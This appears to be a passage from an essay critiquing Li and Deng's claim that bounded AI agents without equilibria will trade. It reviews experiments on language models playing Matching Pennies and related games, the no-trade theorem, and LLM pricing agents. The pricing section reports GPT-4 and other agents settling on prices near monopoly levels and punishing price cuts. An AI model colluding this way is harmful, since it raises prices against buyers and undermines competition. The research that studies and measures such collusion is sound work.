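The first measure is easy to meet, since both mutual cooperation and mutual defection satisfy it in the prisoner's dilemma. Even the model without reasoning scored 100 per cent on it in every game but one.

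The second is harder, but the agents had a lot of help. The prompts described the cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect the opponent to follow it. In posterior sampling, the model only had to choose a label for the opponent's strategy from a short list. The surrounding procedure then simulated possible replies and selected the best. The near-perfect scores show that the agents can follow a cooperative plan with this help, but they are weak evidence that the model would find one by itself.

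Kang's convergence guarantee is probably the strongest so far for ordinary language models, but it doesn't cover Matching Pennies. It doesn't contradict Li and Deng's theorem, because the agents in that theorem commit to sequences without seeing any of the opponent's actions and so have nothing to learn from.

The comparison weakens one of Li and Deng's reasons for modelling language models this way, which is that a deployed language model, unlike a learning system, produces its actions without updating its weights. The weights of Kang's agents do not change either, but the agents still adapt because their prompt includes the record of play.

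### Learning to beat a simpler opponent

Learning is much easier when only one player learns. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) studies an efficient learner whose opponent is a fixed mechanism of limited complexity. In Matching Pennies, the learner only has to predict the opponent's next move. If a forecasting method makes at most *m* mistakes against any opponent in a given class, however long the game lasts, a learner that uses it loses at most *m* rounds.

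Freund and colleagues describe a "contract" game in which the learner earns a payoff only when both sides sign. As in the prisoner's dilemma, predicting the opponent is not enough to do well. Some opponents sign only if the learner recently refused to sign when they were willing, so the learner must give up some payoffs to get others.

Suppose the opponent in Matching Pennies repeats a block of length *k* from the first round. The learner can find the shortest repeating block that fits the opponent's actions so far and use it to predict the next one. Each wrong prediction after the first round rules out a length below *k*, and there are only *k* − 1 such lengths. The first guess may also be wrong, so the learner loses at most *k* rounds. If the block is HHT and the learner first guesses heads, it loses only the third round.

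Some simple mechanisms are hard to predict with this kind of learning. Freund and colleagues point out that a fairly small circuit can compute a pseudo-random function of the recent history of play, and no efficient learner should be able to predict its output.

An opponent that under-uses its capacity is easier to beat if the learner can observe its play. Li and Deng write that if agents may under-use their power, "the ability to predict its behavior breaks down". But the bound of *k* lost rounds depends on the length of the block the opponent actually plays, not on its capacity. An opponent with capacity 100 may win up to 100 rounds with a block of length 100, but at most 2 with a block of length 2. The learner doesn't need to know the opponent's capacity, and the shorter block takes less memory to store.

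Suppose the opponent repeats HT for 1,000 rounds and then switches to repeating a block of 100 moves. A learner that starts over when its forecast fails loses at most 101 more rounds, about as many as it might have lost to the longer block from the beginning. The switch is more dangerous for a learner that concludes from the first 1,000 rounds that the opponent can play only short blocks and removes longer ones from its list, because its beliefs then no longer contain a grain of truth.

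These guarantees also fail if both players are learning. Suppose both use the shortest-block method and predict heads in the first round. Player 1 plays heads to match, and player 2 plays tails to differ and wins. Player 1 then correctly predicts tails in every later round and plays tails. Player 2 sees one heads followed only by tails. The only block that fits is the whole record, so player 2 expects the block to restart with heads, plays tails to differ, and loses every round after the first.

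## How language models play Matching Pennies

Li and Deng treat a deployed language model as a machine that must follow a repeating sequence, because its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, no longer change. But their proof covers only deterministic machines that receive no new information after they start. Most language model agents sample their outputs and read what their opponents have done, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

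### What a deployed agent has besides its weights

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate program, the sampler, uses those probabilities to pick the next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, so the same prompt gives the same answer. At temperature 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged.

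Fixed weights therefore determine the probability of each move, but the sampler picks the move. A model that gives heads 60 per cent and tails 40 per cent is playing a mixed strategy, as long as its opponent can't predict the sampler's draws. The sampler usually uses a pseudo-random generator, but a secret seed protects the model against any opponent who can't work it out.

An agent that plays several rounds normally has the record of play in its prompt. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) added the past moves to the prompt as text before each new round, and most later experiments have done the same. Even at temperature 0, such an agent is an observing opponent, closer to Ben-Porath's automata than to a player in the committed-sequence game. The limit on how much text it can read at once is a weak restriction, because the last 1,000 rounds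 of Matching Pennies can go in 4¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, or about 10⁶⁰², and the agent's next move could depend on which of these occurred.

Some agents also save notes and read them in later sessions, which lets them recognise an opponent whose moves are no longer in the prompt. These notes add no randomness, but outside tools can. In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) asked a model to choose its move in Python code, and the model wrote a call to Python's random module that returns heads or tails with equal probability.

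Li and Deng's description fits an agent that runs at temperature 0, has no source of randomness and never sees its opponent's moves. A rock-paper-scissors experiment in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) tests the description fairly directly for other agents. Before each move, an adversary read the model's probabilities and played whatever beat the most likely move. This adversary has the same advantage as Budinich and Fortnow's observer, who knows the opponent's program but not its coin tosses, and it would win every round against a deterministic model.

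The models played 500 games of ten rounds at temperature 1, with earlier rounds in the prompt. The table gives results for versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The base model was trained only to continue text, while the others were trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. West and Potts call this further training alignment.

| Player | Wins | Ties | Losses |
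|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Base model | 34.4% | 16.2% | 49.4% |
| Tulu, supervised training only | 26.4% | 25.9% | 47.7% |
| Llama-Instruct | 17.0% | 15.9% | 67.1% |

Even Llama-Instruct avoided defeat in a third of the rounds, which a sequence of moves fixed in advance could not have done against this adversary. But its play was far from random. In some rounds it was almost certain to make one particular move, and it was more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. In a hiding game with seven places to hide, a random player would lose about 14 per cent of rounds, while the base model lost 24.5 per cent and Llama-Instruct lost 69 per cent. Alignment seems to have made these models easier to exploit, though not deterministic.

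### Following stated odds

To play a mixed strategy, an agent has to choose suitable odds and then act on them. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, tested only the second step. They asked models to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, making 100 separate requests at each probability. When the probability was 45 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of the 100 requests. It almost never gave the less likely answer at any probability, and raising the temperature to its maximum of 2 had essentially no effect. Seven other models behaved the same way.

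*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) repeated this with six newer models. Three have downloadable weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The models had to choose between two letters with stated odds ranging from 1 in 100 to 99 in 100. When the odds were unequal and the models reasoned before answering, four of the six chose the likelier letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies (0.6 per cent) and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840 (1.2 per cent). If they had followed the odds, they would have chosen it in about 17 per cent of replies.

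Reasoning made Qwen worse at this task. Its average error was 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately and 18.4 when it reasoned first. The sampler still draws every token, but once the model has chosen a letter in its reasoning, it gives that letter a probability close to 1, so the sampler almost always picks it. A keyword search found that Gemma described the result of an imaginary draw in about 64 per cent of its replies, but it never answered with the less likely letter.

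When models can see their own earlier choices, their totals come closer to the requested odds, but their choices are still predictable. Yang and Zhang asked for two answers in one reply, each with a 49 per cent chance of being "1". The first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". Foster had models make ten decisions in a row with a record of their previous choices. At even odds, five of the six models chose the letter named in the instructions between 49 and 55 per cent of the time, but they switched letters from one decision to the next 80 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for a fair coin. All 48 of Gemma's sequences had exactly five of each letter, which a fair coin would produce in about 12 of 48.

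An opponent who always bet on a switch would therefore win most rounds, even though the sequences fold to something close to a fair coin in Li and Deng's terms.

A change to the prompt can make a model's choices more random without any outside tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told models to write a random string of characters, then use it to make the choice. One method the models came up with was to add up the characters' numerical codes, divide the sum by the number of options and use the remainder to select one.

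This works because adding many biased characters removes most of the bias. Suppose there are two options and each character, independently of the others, has an even code 80 per cent of the time. With *n* characters, the probability that the sum is even is

1/2 + 0.6^*n*/2,

which is 80 per cent for one character but 50.3 per cent for ten. Characters that a language model writes are not fully independent, but Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for correlated characters with a suitable random hash function.

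In their tests, when two options had unequal odds, the method reduced the gap between stated and actual frequencies by 85 to 98 per cent in all five models. They measured the gap by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the frequencies match exactly. At even odds, the method helped four of the five models, but QwQ-32B, which was already close, got slightly worse. They also report that the method let a model play a mixed strategy in rock-paper-scissors against programs that exploit patterns. The randomness in the string comes from the sampler, so the models already had enough randomness to mix but failed to use it when they answered in the ordinary way.

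### Choosing the odds

In Foster's main experiment, the model chooses the odds. The experiment uses a version of Matching Pennies that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested on people in 2001. Row wants to match, Column wants to differ, and *u* is a sum of money.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *ku*, *u* | *u*, 2*u* |
| Row plays Bottom | *u*, 2*u* | 2*u*, *u* |

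When *k* is 2, the winner always gets 2*u* and the loser *u*, so the game is ordinary Matching Pennies with different payoffs. Raising *k* to 4 or 8 makes a match on Top more valuable to Row.

Row's equilibrium strategy doesn't change, because it depends only on Column's prizes. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column expects (2 − *p*)*u* from Left and (1 + *p*)*u* from Right, and these are equal only when *p* is 1/2. Column must also make Row indifferent, so Column plays Left with probability 1/*k*. When *k* is 8, Row should still choose Top half the time and Column should choose Left 12.5 per cent of the time.

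Each game was a single round in a new conversation, against an opponent described as another participant. Foster did not tell the models the equilibrium or ask them to randomise. The table gives their choices when *k* was 8. Foster tested immediate answers only in the three open models.

| Model | Row plays Top, immediate answer | Row plays Top, with reasoning | Column plays Left, immediate answer | Column plays Left, with reasoning |
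|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8 | 65.3% | 99.4% | 52.4% | 1.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 97.2% | 99.7% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 55.4% | 96.9% | 53.7% | 46.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 95.0% | – | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 97.5% | – | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 98.9% | – | 0.0% |

With reasoning, every model playing Row went for the large prize nearly every time, as 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's human players had done. Qwen and Nemotron played much closer to equilibrium without reasoning. The resemblance to people may come partly from training data, since Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42 per cent of its replies as Row when *k* was 4.

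Foster read a sample of the reasoning at the two higher prizes. In all 28 replies from Gemma and Qwen, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be tossing a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

For a single decision, a fixed choice earns as much on average as any other against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, so it is not clearly a mistake. It becomes a mistake when the opponent knows how the model reasons. Two copies of Gemma in Row's position at the higher prizes made the same choice at least 99 per cent of the time, so an opponent who had studied one copy could predict the other's choice.

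Column's play was sometimes more random than the reasoning suggests. Gemma and Haiku chose Left about as often as in equilibrium, and their choices varied between replies to the same prompt. In the sampled replies, some chose Right because it has the larger equilibrium probability, and others chose Left because it offered larger joint earnings. Those that chose Left had often first concluded that either action would earn Column the same. The sampler influenced which argument a reply used, so an opponent who knew only the prompt would face a mixed strategy, even though each reply argued for a definite choice.

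In other cases, shares near one half were an artefact of the experimental design. When *k* was 2, Gemma chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, and Qwen did so in 1,432. Foster listed each action first in half the prompts, so the combined share of Top was about 50 per cent even though the choice for any one prompt was almost certain. Labels also affected choices. Without reasoning, Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z rather than W. Because of such biases, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) replaced the usual names of the moves in rock-paper-scissors before testing models.

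Yang and Zhang ran a similar one-off game in which the matching player wins or loses $1.50 by picking heads and $1 by picking tails. In equilibrium, that player picks heads 40 per cent of the time. The models could work out this strategy but could not carry it out. As the payoffs varied, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 again almost always chose whichever action was more likely in equilibrium, while three other models followed less regular patterns that were also wrong.

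### Giving the model a coin

Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. When the odds were stated, all six models used it in nearly every decision, and their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. Chance alone would produce about that much error in samples of this size. The tool was a pseudo-random generator whose seeds the models never saw.

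In the game, the models had to decide whether to use the tool, and several stopped using it when the prize for Top went up. Gemma used it to get a number in 98 per cent of decisions when *k* was 2 but in only 2 per cent when *k* was 8. It seems to have used the tool to break ties, not to avoid being predicted.

Foster measured how much an opponent could gain from this by splitting the replies to each prompt in half, finding the opponent's best action against one half and calculating the opponent's payoff from that action against the other. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both positions and all prizes.

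| Model | Used the tool when *k* was 8 | Row plays Top when *k* was 8, with tool | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 56% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 2% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 93% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

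If Row always chooses Top, an opponent playing Column can choose Right every time and earn 2*u* instead of 1.5*u*, a third more. An opponent playing Row can gain more because of the large prize. Without the tool, Nemotron chose the first-listed action in 95.5 per cent of its replies as Column, so an opponent who knew the order could play Top whenever Left came first.

Foster concludes that most of the models remained exploitable, because the gains with the tool were statistically distinguishable from zero for four of the six. Qwen is among the four and Luna is not, although their gains were almost the same, because Foster collected four times as many replies from Qwen and could measure its gain more precisely. The gains also assume a hypothetical opponent that knows the exact prompt and has samples of the model's replies to it, while the model has no chance to respond to being exploited.

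Lingyu Yang (2025) also studied the decision to randomise in an earlier experiment, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* Two models each have seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both pick an unused horse, and the faster one wins a point. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Before each choice, Yang gave each model a private random pick that it could follow or ignore.

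The weaker of the five models mostly ignored the random picks, even after Yang told them that choosing at random was the equilibrium. With the same hint, stronger models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini followed the picks more often when they faced each other. Against weaker models, they played more deterministically and won. This makes sense because a player who randomises can't exploit a predictable opponent. But each pair played only ten tournaments, so luck could explain some individual results.

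### Repeated play between two models

A single decision can reveal a habit that an opponent could exploit, but it can't show how play develops. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play 50 rounds of Matching Pennies against each other, with the full record of play in the prompt. They used two Llama 3 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen2.5 models (32 and 72 billion).

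At temperature 0, when each of the three larger models played a copy of itself, both players alternated between heads and tails in sync. Player 1 therefore won all 50 rounds with Llama 70B and with Qwen 72B, and 46 of 50 with Qwen 32B. The prompt told player 2 to differ from player 1 and showed that it was losing, but player 2 did not change its pattern. Copies of the small Llama model began the same way, but then player 2 settled on tails and player 1 kept losing. Player 2 won 37 of those 50 rounds.

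This is lock-in with one-sided exploitation. Of these experiments, it comes closest to Li and Deng's model, because both players are deterministic and each repeats a block of two moves. Player 2 could gain 1, the largest possible amount, by shifting its sequence by one round, so the pair is as far from equilibrium as it could be. Yet neither player adjusts. Play alternates between the two cells of the payoff table where player 1 wins. If the loser of each round switched, play would instead cycle through all four cells.

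The players' overall frequencies don't reveal any of this. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure how far each player's frequencies are from the fair-coin equilibrium, and for the three larger models at temperature 0 the distance is exactly zero. They warn that systematic exploitation can occur even when the distance is low.

Sampling at temperature 0.7 weakened the pattern but did not remove it. When two different large models played each other and answered without reasoning, they still alternated in step, so each chose heads and tails about equally often. Player 1 finished as many as 64 points ahead, which corresponds to 41 wins and 9 losses with payoffs of +1 and −1.

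When the models reasoned step by step before each move, the advantage shifted to player 2 in 11 of the 12 pairings of different models. Player 2 may have noticed the alternation and played against it, although totals over 50 rounds can't confirm this. Yet when the larger models played copies of themselves, their move frequencies were further from equilibrium with reasoning than without it. A model can therefore look less like an equilibrium player yet be harder to beat, or the reverse.

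Foster summarises this study as finding that models lock into near-pure actions, meaning they choose the same side nearly every time. But among copies playing each other without reasoning, only the 8-billion-parameter model drifted towards one side. At temperature 0.7, its average distance from equilibrium was 0.43, the same as if both players had shown one side about 72 per cent of the time. The larger models were predictable because they alternated between sides, so an opponent needs a different strategy to beat them than to beat a player who favours one side.

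The prompt may have encouraged the alternation, because it gave 50/50 as the only equilibrium and alternating is an easy way to produce equal totals. But the models did no better without such a hint. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also randomly generated 12 games that have only a mixed equilibrium and labelled the actions Circle and Square. No model came near equilibrium in any of them. In five of the 12 games, the small Llama model at temperature 0 repeated the same pair of actions from the second round on, and one player lost each of those rounds.

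All four models are older and smaller than the best ones now in use, so newer models might stop following such patterns sooner. Fifty rounds is also a short game, though ten rounds provide plenty of evidence that an opponent is alternating.

### When the weights change as well

The players in these experiments can adapt only by reading the record of past rounds. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, instead trained two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, while they played Matching Pennies against each other, using reinforcement learning to adjust each copy's weights to increase its winnings.

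In the basic version, both players saw only the previous round and updated their weights after each 20-round game. In the other version, one player was a "shaper" that also saw running totals of how often each pair of moves had occurred, and it updated its weights only after a series of five games. It could therefore learn how its play affected the opponent's updates, while the opponent treated it as a fixed part of the environment.

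After training, the shaper could exploit its opponent in Matching Pennies by keeping it away from the game's only equilibrium, where neither player has anything to exploit. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe this less exactly, as guiding the opponent to an "exploitable" equilibrium.

In Fujimoto and colleagues' model, by contrast, the player with more memory ends up teaching its opponent to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. The difference may come from the players' objectives. Their player adjusts its strategy to raise its payoff against the opponent's current strategy. The shaper is rewarded in training for its total winnings over several of the opponent's updates, so it has a reason not to teach the opponent to randomise.

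## Does a missing equilibrium mean that agents will trade?

Li and Deng's title asks whether AI will trade, but their theorems are about equilibrium. They connect the two by interpreting an equilibrium as "no trade" and the lack of one as trade. This interpretation comes from the no-trade theorem in economics, which shows why rational people who start with the same beliefs should not bet against each other, even after each learns something the other doesn't know.

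### How an offer to bet can defeat itself

The theorem goes back to Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). An event is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Aumann proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those revised probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen different evidence.

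Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied the idea to markets. In their model, traders start from a Pareto-optimal position, in which no further trade could help one of them without harming another. Each then receives private information, and all agree on how to interpret it. Milgrom and Stokey proved that if it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone, nobody strictly gains from it, and traders who dislike risk will not trade at all.

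The proof is by contradiction. If someone strictly gained, the traders could have agreed in advance to make this trade exactly when it would be common knowledge that the trade was acceptable to all of them. That agreement would have helped at least one of them and harmed nobody, so the starting position could not have been Pareto-optimal.

We can retell Milgrom and Stokey's example as a bet on a harvest. Trader 2 pays trader 1 a dollar if the harvest is good, and trader 1 pays trader 2 a dollar if it is bad. There are five possible crop reports, and each trader learns only roughly which one is correct.

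| Report | Probability of this report and a good harvest | Probability of this report and a bad harvest | Trader 1 learns | Trader 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the correct report is 3. Trader 1 knows that it is 3 or 4, so he gives a good harvest a probability of 20/30, or two-thirds. Trader 2 knows that it is 2 or 3 and gives a bad harvest the same probability, so both want to bet.

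But each should also consider what the other's acceptance reveals. Trader 2 would refuse after report 1, when a good harvest is very likely. So if trader 1 learns "1 or 2" and trader 2 accepts, the report must be 2, and trader 1 has only a one in four chance of winning. Trader 1 should therefore refuse after learning "1 or 2". For the same reason, trader 2 should refuse after learning "4 or 5".

Trader 1 has learned "3 or 4". Trader 2 would refuse after report 4, so if trader 2 accepts, the report is 3 and the odds are even. A trader who dislikes risk at all will turn that bet down. *Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1982) shows that talking has the same effect. If two people share priors and know what kind of information the other receives, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough to make it unacceptable.

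### From a missing equilibrium to trade

Li and Deng's argument has six steps:

1. The agents have the same beliefs and no private information.
2. A game of private information with only one possible state of the world is an ordinary game, such as Matching Pennies, and its equilibria are Nash equilibria.
3. Rational agents do not trade in equilibrium, so a Nash equilibrium means "no trade".
4. When computation is limited, there may be no equilibrium.
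5. Without an equilibrium, agents keep adjusting their strategies.
6. This adjustment is a form of trade.

Step 1 is an assumption, and steps 2 and 4 are sound mathematics. The first problem is step 3. *Learning and Belief Based Trade* describes the simplest no-trade result, which covers Nash equilibria among risk-averse agents who have a common prior and start from a Pareto-optimal position. Outside those conditions, agents often trade in equilibrium. For example, if a seller values a bicycle at $50 and a buyer values it at $100, a sale at $75 benefits both. The theorem also doesn't imply that agents trade when there is no equilibrium, but Li and Deng treat the two claims as equivalent.

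*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary trade, where agents trade because a deal can benefit both sides. In 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models, aggressive opening offers, measured concessions and patience were associated with both the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of deals.

Matching Pennies has no goods or prices, and neither player can refuse to play. If we treat it as a bet, money changes hands in every round, even in equilibrium, when both players toss fair coins.

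Suppose the players can refuse to play a round. If one or both refuse, each gets 1/2, as if they had split the stake. Both can then refuse every round, which takes a block of length 1. A player whose opponent always refuses gets 1/2 whatever they do, so both always refusing is an exact equilibrium for any capacities, even without randomness.

If the players may also use less than their full capacity, nobody bets in any equilibrium of this new game, except in opening rounds that don't affect the long-run average. Each player can guarantee 1/2 by staying out, so each must get 1/2 in equilibrium. If the player with the smaller capacity kept playing heads or tails in some rounds, the other could use a block of the same length, win all of those rounds and average more than 1/2. Trade is normally voluntary, and making Matching Pennies voluntary restores the equilibrium and the classic conclusion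 that nobody bets.

Step 5 needs a rule for how agents adjust, but the model has none. Agents may not adjust at all. For example, some language models kept playing the same pattern while losing every round.

Step 6 confuses adjusting, which one party can decide to do alone, with trading, which takes an agreement between two. A shop can change its prices every hour and sell nothing, while a café can buy milk every day without changing the amount or the price. Milgrom and Stokey prove that when private information arrives in their market, prices can move to reflect everything the traders know between them, even though nobody trades.

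### The advice to compute less

Li and Deng expect AI agents from different companies to differ slightly in computing power. If such agents always use all their computing power, they may reach equilibrium and stop trading. Li and Deng call this the "silence of the market" and regard it as a serious economic risk. They therefore suggest designing agents that can strategically limit their computation, to keep markets active.

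This advice depends on steps 3, 5 and 6, and on a theorem about one game. Even if we accept all of that, it is hard to see why a lack of trade would be harmful. In the no-trade theorem, nobody trades because no worthwhile trades remain, so the theorem gives no reason to expect agents to stop trading before then. Constant adjustment in Matching Pennies wouldn't create value either, because the players always share a total of 1 per round. Kang sees equilibrium in nearly the opposite way, as the stability that lets us predict what markets full of AI agents will do.

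### Limited reasoning as a source of trade

Li and Deng's broader idea, that limited computation could cause trade between agents with the same beliefs, is more promising than their model of it. The harvest bet is an example. Milgrom and Stokey describe trader 1 learning "3 or 4" and reasoning only one step ahead. Trader 2 would find the bet attractive after either report, since a bad harvest has a probability of 2/3 given "2 or 3" and 5/9 given "4 or 5". Trader 1 therefore concludes that an acceptance reveals nothing, and bets. Trader 2 reasons the same way. They have identical priors and bet only because neither takes the reasoning far enough.

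Even a trader with unlimited computing power might bet with someone who reasons badly. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out that Aumann's proof relies on several unstated assumptions, including common knowledge that both people revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. Agents with limited computation may break that rule, or suspect each other of breaking it. This would give them a reason to trade other than differing priors, which is what Li and Deng want. But it depends on private information, which their model removes, and it doesn't require a missing equilibrium.

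There is some evidence that AI agents have this weakness. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, gave three agents private signals that together determined the answer to a yes-or-no question. The agents then traded a security worth 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. In theory, rational traders drive the security's price to the correct value in every Nash equilibrium. The experiment used eight language models and 1,772 markets at four levels of difficulty.

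The median market's probability for the correct answer was almost 1 in the two easier settings, 0.73 in the hard setting and 0.5, no better than a guess, in the hardest. In a later run of 576 markets, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in all but the hardest setting. There they failed about as often as the earlier models, though more of their failures were prices near 0.5 and fewer were confident errors. Most people also manage no more than about two steps of this kind of reasoning.

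So agents often failed to use others' trades to work out what those others knew, which is the skill that stops the harvest bet. But the trades don't contradict the no-trade theorem, because an automated market maker accepted every order. A stricter test would be to let agents bet only with each other and count how often both accept.

### What pricing agents do

Pricing experiments have goods, prices and buyers, so we can use them to test whether equilibrium and trade are opposites. Most use a form of Bertrand competition, in which sellers set prices simultaneously and buyers respond. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) studied two sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that their prices stayed above the single-round equilibrium, and that the sellers punished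 price cuts before returning to the high price.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market 42 times, for 300 periods each. They told the agents only to pursue long-run profit, and the agents quickly reached prices above the equilibrium level. With one of the two prompts, profits came close to monopoly profits. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices. Prices also stayed above the equilibrium level in a later test with GPT-5.2.

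Lee used four sellers and inexpensive models from four companies, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. Each unit costs 1 to make. The single-round equilibrium price is 1.33, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is 2.05. The table covers the last 50 periods. It shows profit on a scale from 0 per cent at the equilibrium profit to 100 per cent at the monopoly profit, and counts a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods.

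| Sellers | Average price | Profit | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

This market has an equilibrium in pure strategies, but the GPT sellers never settled on prices. Their profits were low because their prices drifted so high that buyers left. Other sellers settled far from equilibrium. In four runs, the Gemini sellers kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the equilibrium profit. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 16 times as much in that period.

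Equilibrium does not mean "no trade". Under the same formula, about 98 per cent of potential buyers buy at the equilibrium price, compared with 76 per cent at the monopoly price and 7 per cent at a price of 3.00.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets all the buyers and sellers who tie share them. With two sellers, competitive prices go up to about 0.13 and the ceiling is 0.36. The researchers paired seven standard learning algorithms in every possible way, and after ten million periods 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price. The behavior of language models depended on their setup. "Full-record" agents saw all recent prices and chose a new price every period, while "summary" agents saw only summaries of past results and chose probabilities for a list of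 prices.

| Two sellers | Prices |
|---|---|
| Two full-record agents (5 runs) | stayed well above the competitive level |
| Two summary agents (20 runs) | fell to near the competitive level |
| One of each, both seeing the other's prices (1 run) | settled near the ceiling |
| One of each, rival's prices hidden from the summary agent (1 run) | cycled, averaging 0.26 late in the run |

In the cycling run, the full-record agent repeatedly returned to a high price, then briefly undercut its rival to win back buyers. In a single run with three full-record agents, they kept undercutting each other and resetting their prices. In a single run with four, they held their prices at the ceiling from period 74 onward. Bichler and colleagues warn against reading these patterns as equilibria, since a seller at a steady high price might still gain by cutting it. All of these markets have an equilibrium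 near cost, so its existence can't explain why some settled and others cycled.

These markets only partly resemble Matching Pennies. Each seller wants to charge slightly less than the other, but unlike in Matching Pennies, both can profit if prices stay high.

*Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices* (2025) gives a closer example, a market in which some buyers are loyal to one seller and others compare offers. In a simulation, the sellers took turns choosing the best reply to each other's price. With large price steps, the market has an equilibrium in fixed prices, and prices settled there. With very small steps, it has none, and prices went into an Edgeworth cycle, in which sellers undercut each other until one does better by raising its price again.

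In this simulation, adjustment never ends when there is no equilibrium, because the researchers supplied an adjustment rule, which Li and Deng's model lacks. But buyers can buy whether prices settle or cycle. A price cycle also doesn't prove that an equilibrium is missing. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) notes that Edgeworth cycles can be equilibria in Bertrand competition when sellers' strategies take account of how rivals will respond.
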